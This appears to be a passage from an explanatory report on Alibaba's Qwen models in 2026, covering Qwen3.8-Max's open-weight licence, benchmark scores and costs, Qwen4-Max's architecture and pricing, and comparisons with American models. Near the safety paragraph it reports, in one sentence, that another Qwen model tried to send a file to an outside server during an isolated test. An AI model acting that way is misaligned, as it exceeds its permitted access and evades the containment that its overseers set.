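Unlike the version Alibaba sold, the open version has no image or video input and lacks the full million-token window, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, although NVIDIA lists the full window. The licence resembles the permissive MIT licence but adds conditions for large businesses. Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Companies that earn over $50 million a year from hosting it, or from coding assistants built on it, need a separate licence.

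Alibaba didn't explain in its announcement why it opened the weights, but competition is a likely reason. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, then the largest and strongest open model, only days before Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max.

Reports of its Intelligence Index score differ slightly. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* gives 56, up from 46 for Qwen3.7-Max, and The Batch gives 58, up from 47. The gain was ten or eleven points in less than three months. However, Qwen3.7-Max had scored 56.6 in May, so changes to the index can shift an unchanged model's score by as much as this gain.

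Qwen3.8-Max improved partly by working longer. On GDPval-AA, the office-work test, it took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for its predecessor. The test resends the whole conversation at each step, so input tokens rose fifteenfold. Alibaba cut its prices by a fifth, to $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, but The Decoder reports that the average cost of an index task still rose from $0.53 to $1.14. The model also guessed more. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience rose from 23 to 40 percent, while the share of all questions it answered correctly stayed at about 31 percent.

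### November: closed again

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on November 11 and released it to all customers five days later, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Alibaba kept the weights closed. In the launch post, it promises smaller open models from the same generation but gives no sizes or dates, and doesn't mention releasing Qwen4-Max's weights, as Park (2026) notes in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*.

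The model has as many parameters in its main network as Qwen3.8-Max but uses a quarter fewer for each token. It keeps the pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. In the attention layers, a small component called an indexer now selects relevant blocks of earlier text, and the layer ignores the rest. This reduces computation in the layers where it grew fastest as inputs got longer.

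Another 328 billion parameters form a lookup table for short runs of tokens. In *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, Deutscher (2026) compares the table to a cache of frequent calculations. The table adds capacity with little extra computation, but Park points out that Alibaba has not published the formulas.

The price fell by another 25 percent, to $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. The price of cached input fell by 70 percent. A request with 20,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs $0.075, compared with the $0.084 Alibaba charged for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. With 180,000 input tokens and the same output, the request would cost $0.315 instead of $0.690, if the same price applies to long prompts.

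On Work360, Alibaba's internal test of office tasks, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, or 62 percent (58 percent in Chinese yuan). The model used up to 35 percent fewer tokens. Together with the standard price cut, that would reduce the cost by at most about half (1 − 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.51), so much of the remaining saving probably comes from cheaper cached input.

Alibaba also described safety work, which its January post had not mentioned. It removed training data that could make the model better at cyberattacks and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks earlier, the Canadian AI company Cohere had reported that another Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to send a file to a Beijing server in an isolated test.

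### What became of heavy mode

Alibaba seems to have stopped publicizing heavy mode. The August announcement of Qwen3.8-Max doesn't mention heavy mode or experience extraction. The reports on Qwen4-Max by Deutscher and TechNode don't mention them either, though short news articles could easily leave out such a feature.

The testing notes for Qwen3.5 describe a different technique, "context-folding", which deletes older tool results during a long search, much as Moonshot's software did for Kimi K2.5. This lets a single attempt run longer, whereas heavy mode uses lessons from several attempts. Qwen3.5 scored 69.0 on BrowseComp with context-folding and 78.6 with a strategy that discards more.

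Later models also offered simpler ways to use extra computation. Developers could set Qwen3.8-Max's reasoning effort for each request, from none to "xhigh". For Qwen4-Max, Alibaba released a plugin that makes the model deliver a quick draft and then improve it over several rounds, guided by the user's comments. In heavy mode, the model was guided by notes from its own attempts instead.

### The distance to the American models

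Epoch AI's composite index scores several of these models on one scale. The table takes all its scores from the August 2026 version of the index and compares each Alibaba release with a leading American model already available at the time.

| Date | Alibaba's model | Score | American model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 16 | Qwen3.5-Plus | 147.0 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 8.9 |
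| April 20 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 149.8 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 8.1 |
| May 19 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 8.1 |

Alibaba gained about six points in three months, and American developers gained nearly as many. Five months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max roughly matched its score of 153.8 on the same scale, but the uncertainty ranges are wide, at roughly 151 to 160 for both models.

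Artificial Analysis changed the scale of its Intelligence Index between January and November, so the scores can't show whether Qwen narrowed its gap with the American flagships. Qwen3-Max-Thinking was ten points behind GPT-5.2 on version 4.0. On version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen4-Max 43, well behind the American flagships of November. That score can't be read as a decline from Qwen3.8-Max's 56 or 58, which come from an earlier version.

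In Alibaba's own results, Qwen4-Max came first on four of 16 benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 led the others. It narrowly beat Opus 5.5 on the coding test DeepSWE, 75.7 to 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 59.6, while Qwen4-Max reached only 48.5. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported the company's claim to have beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks.
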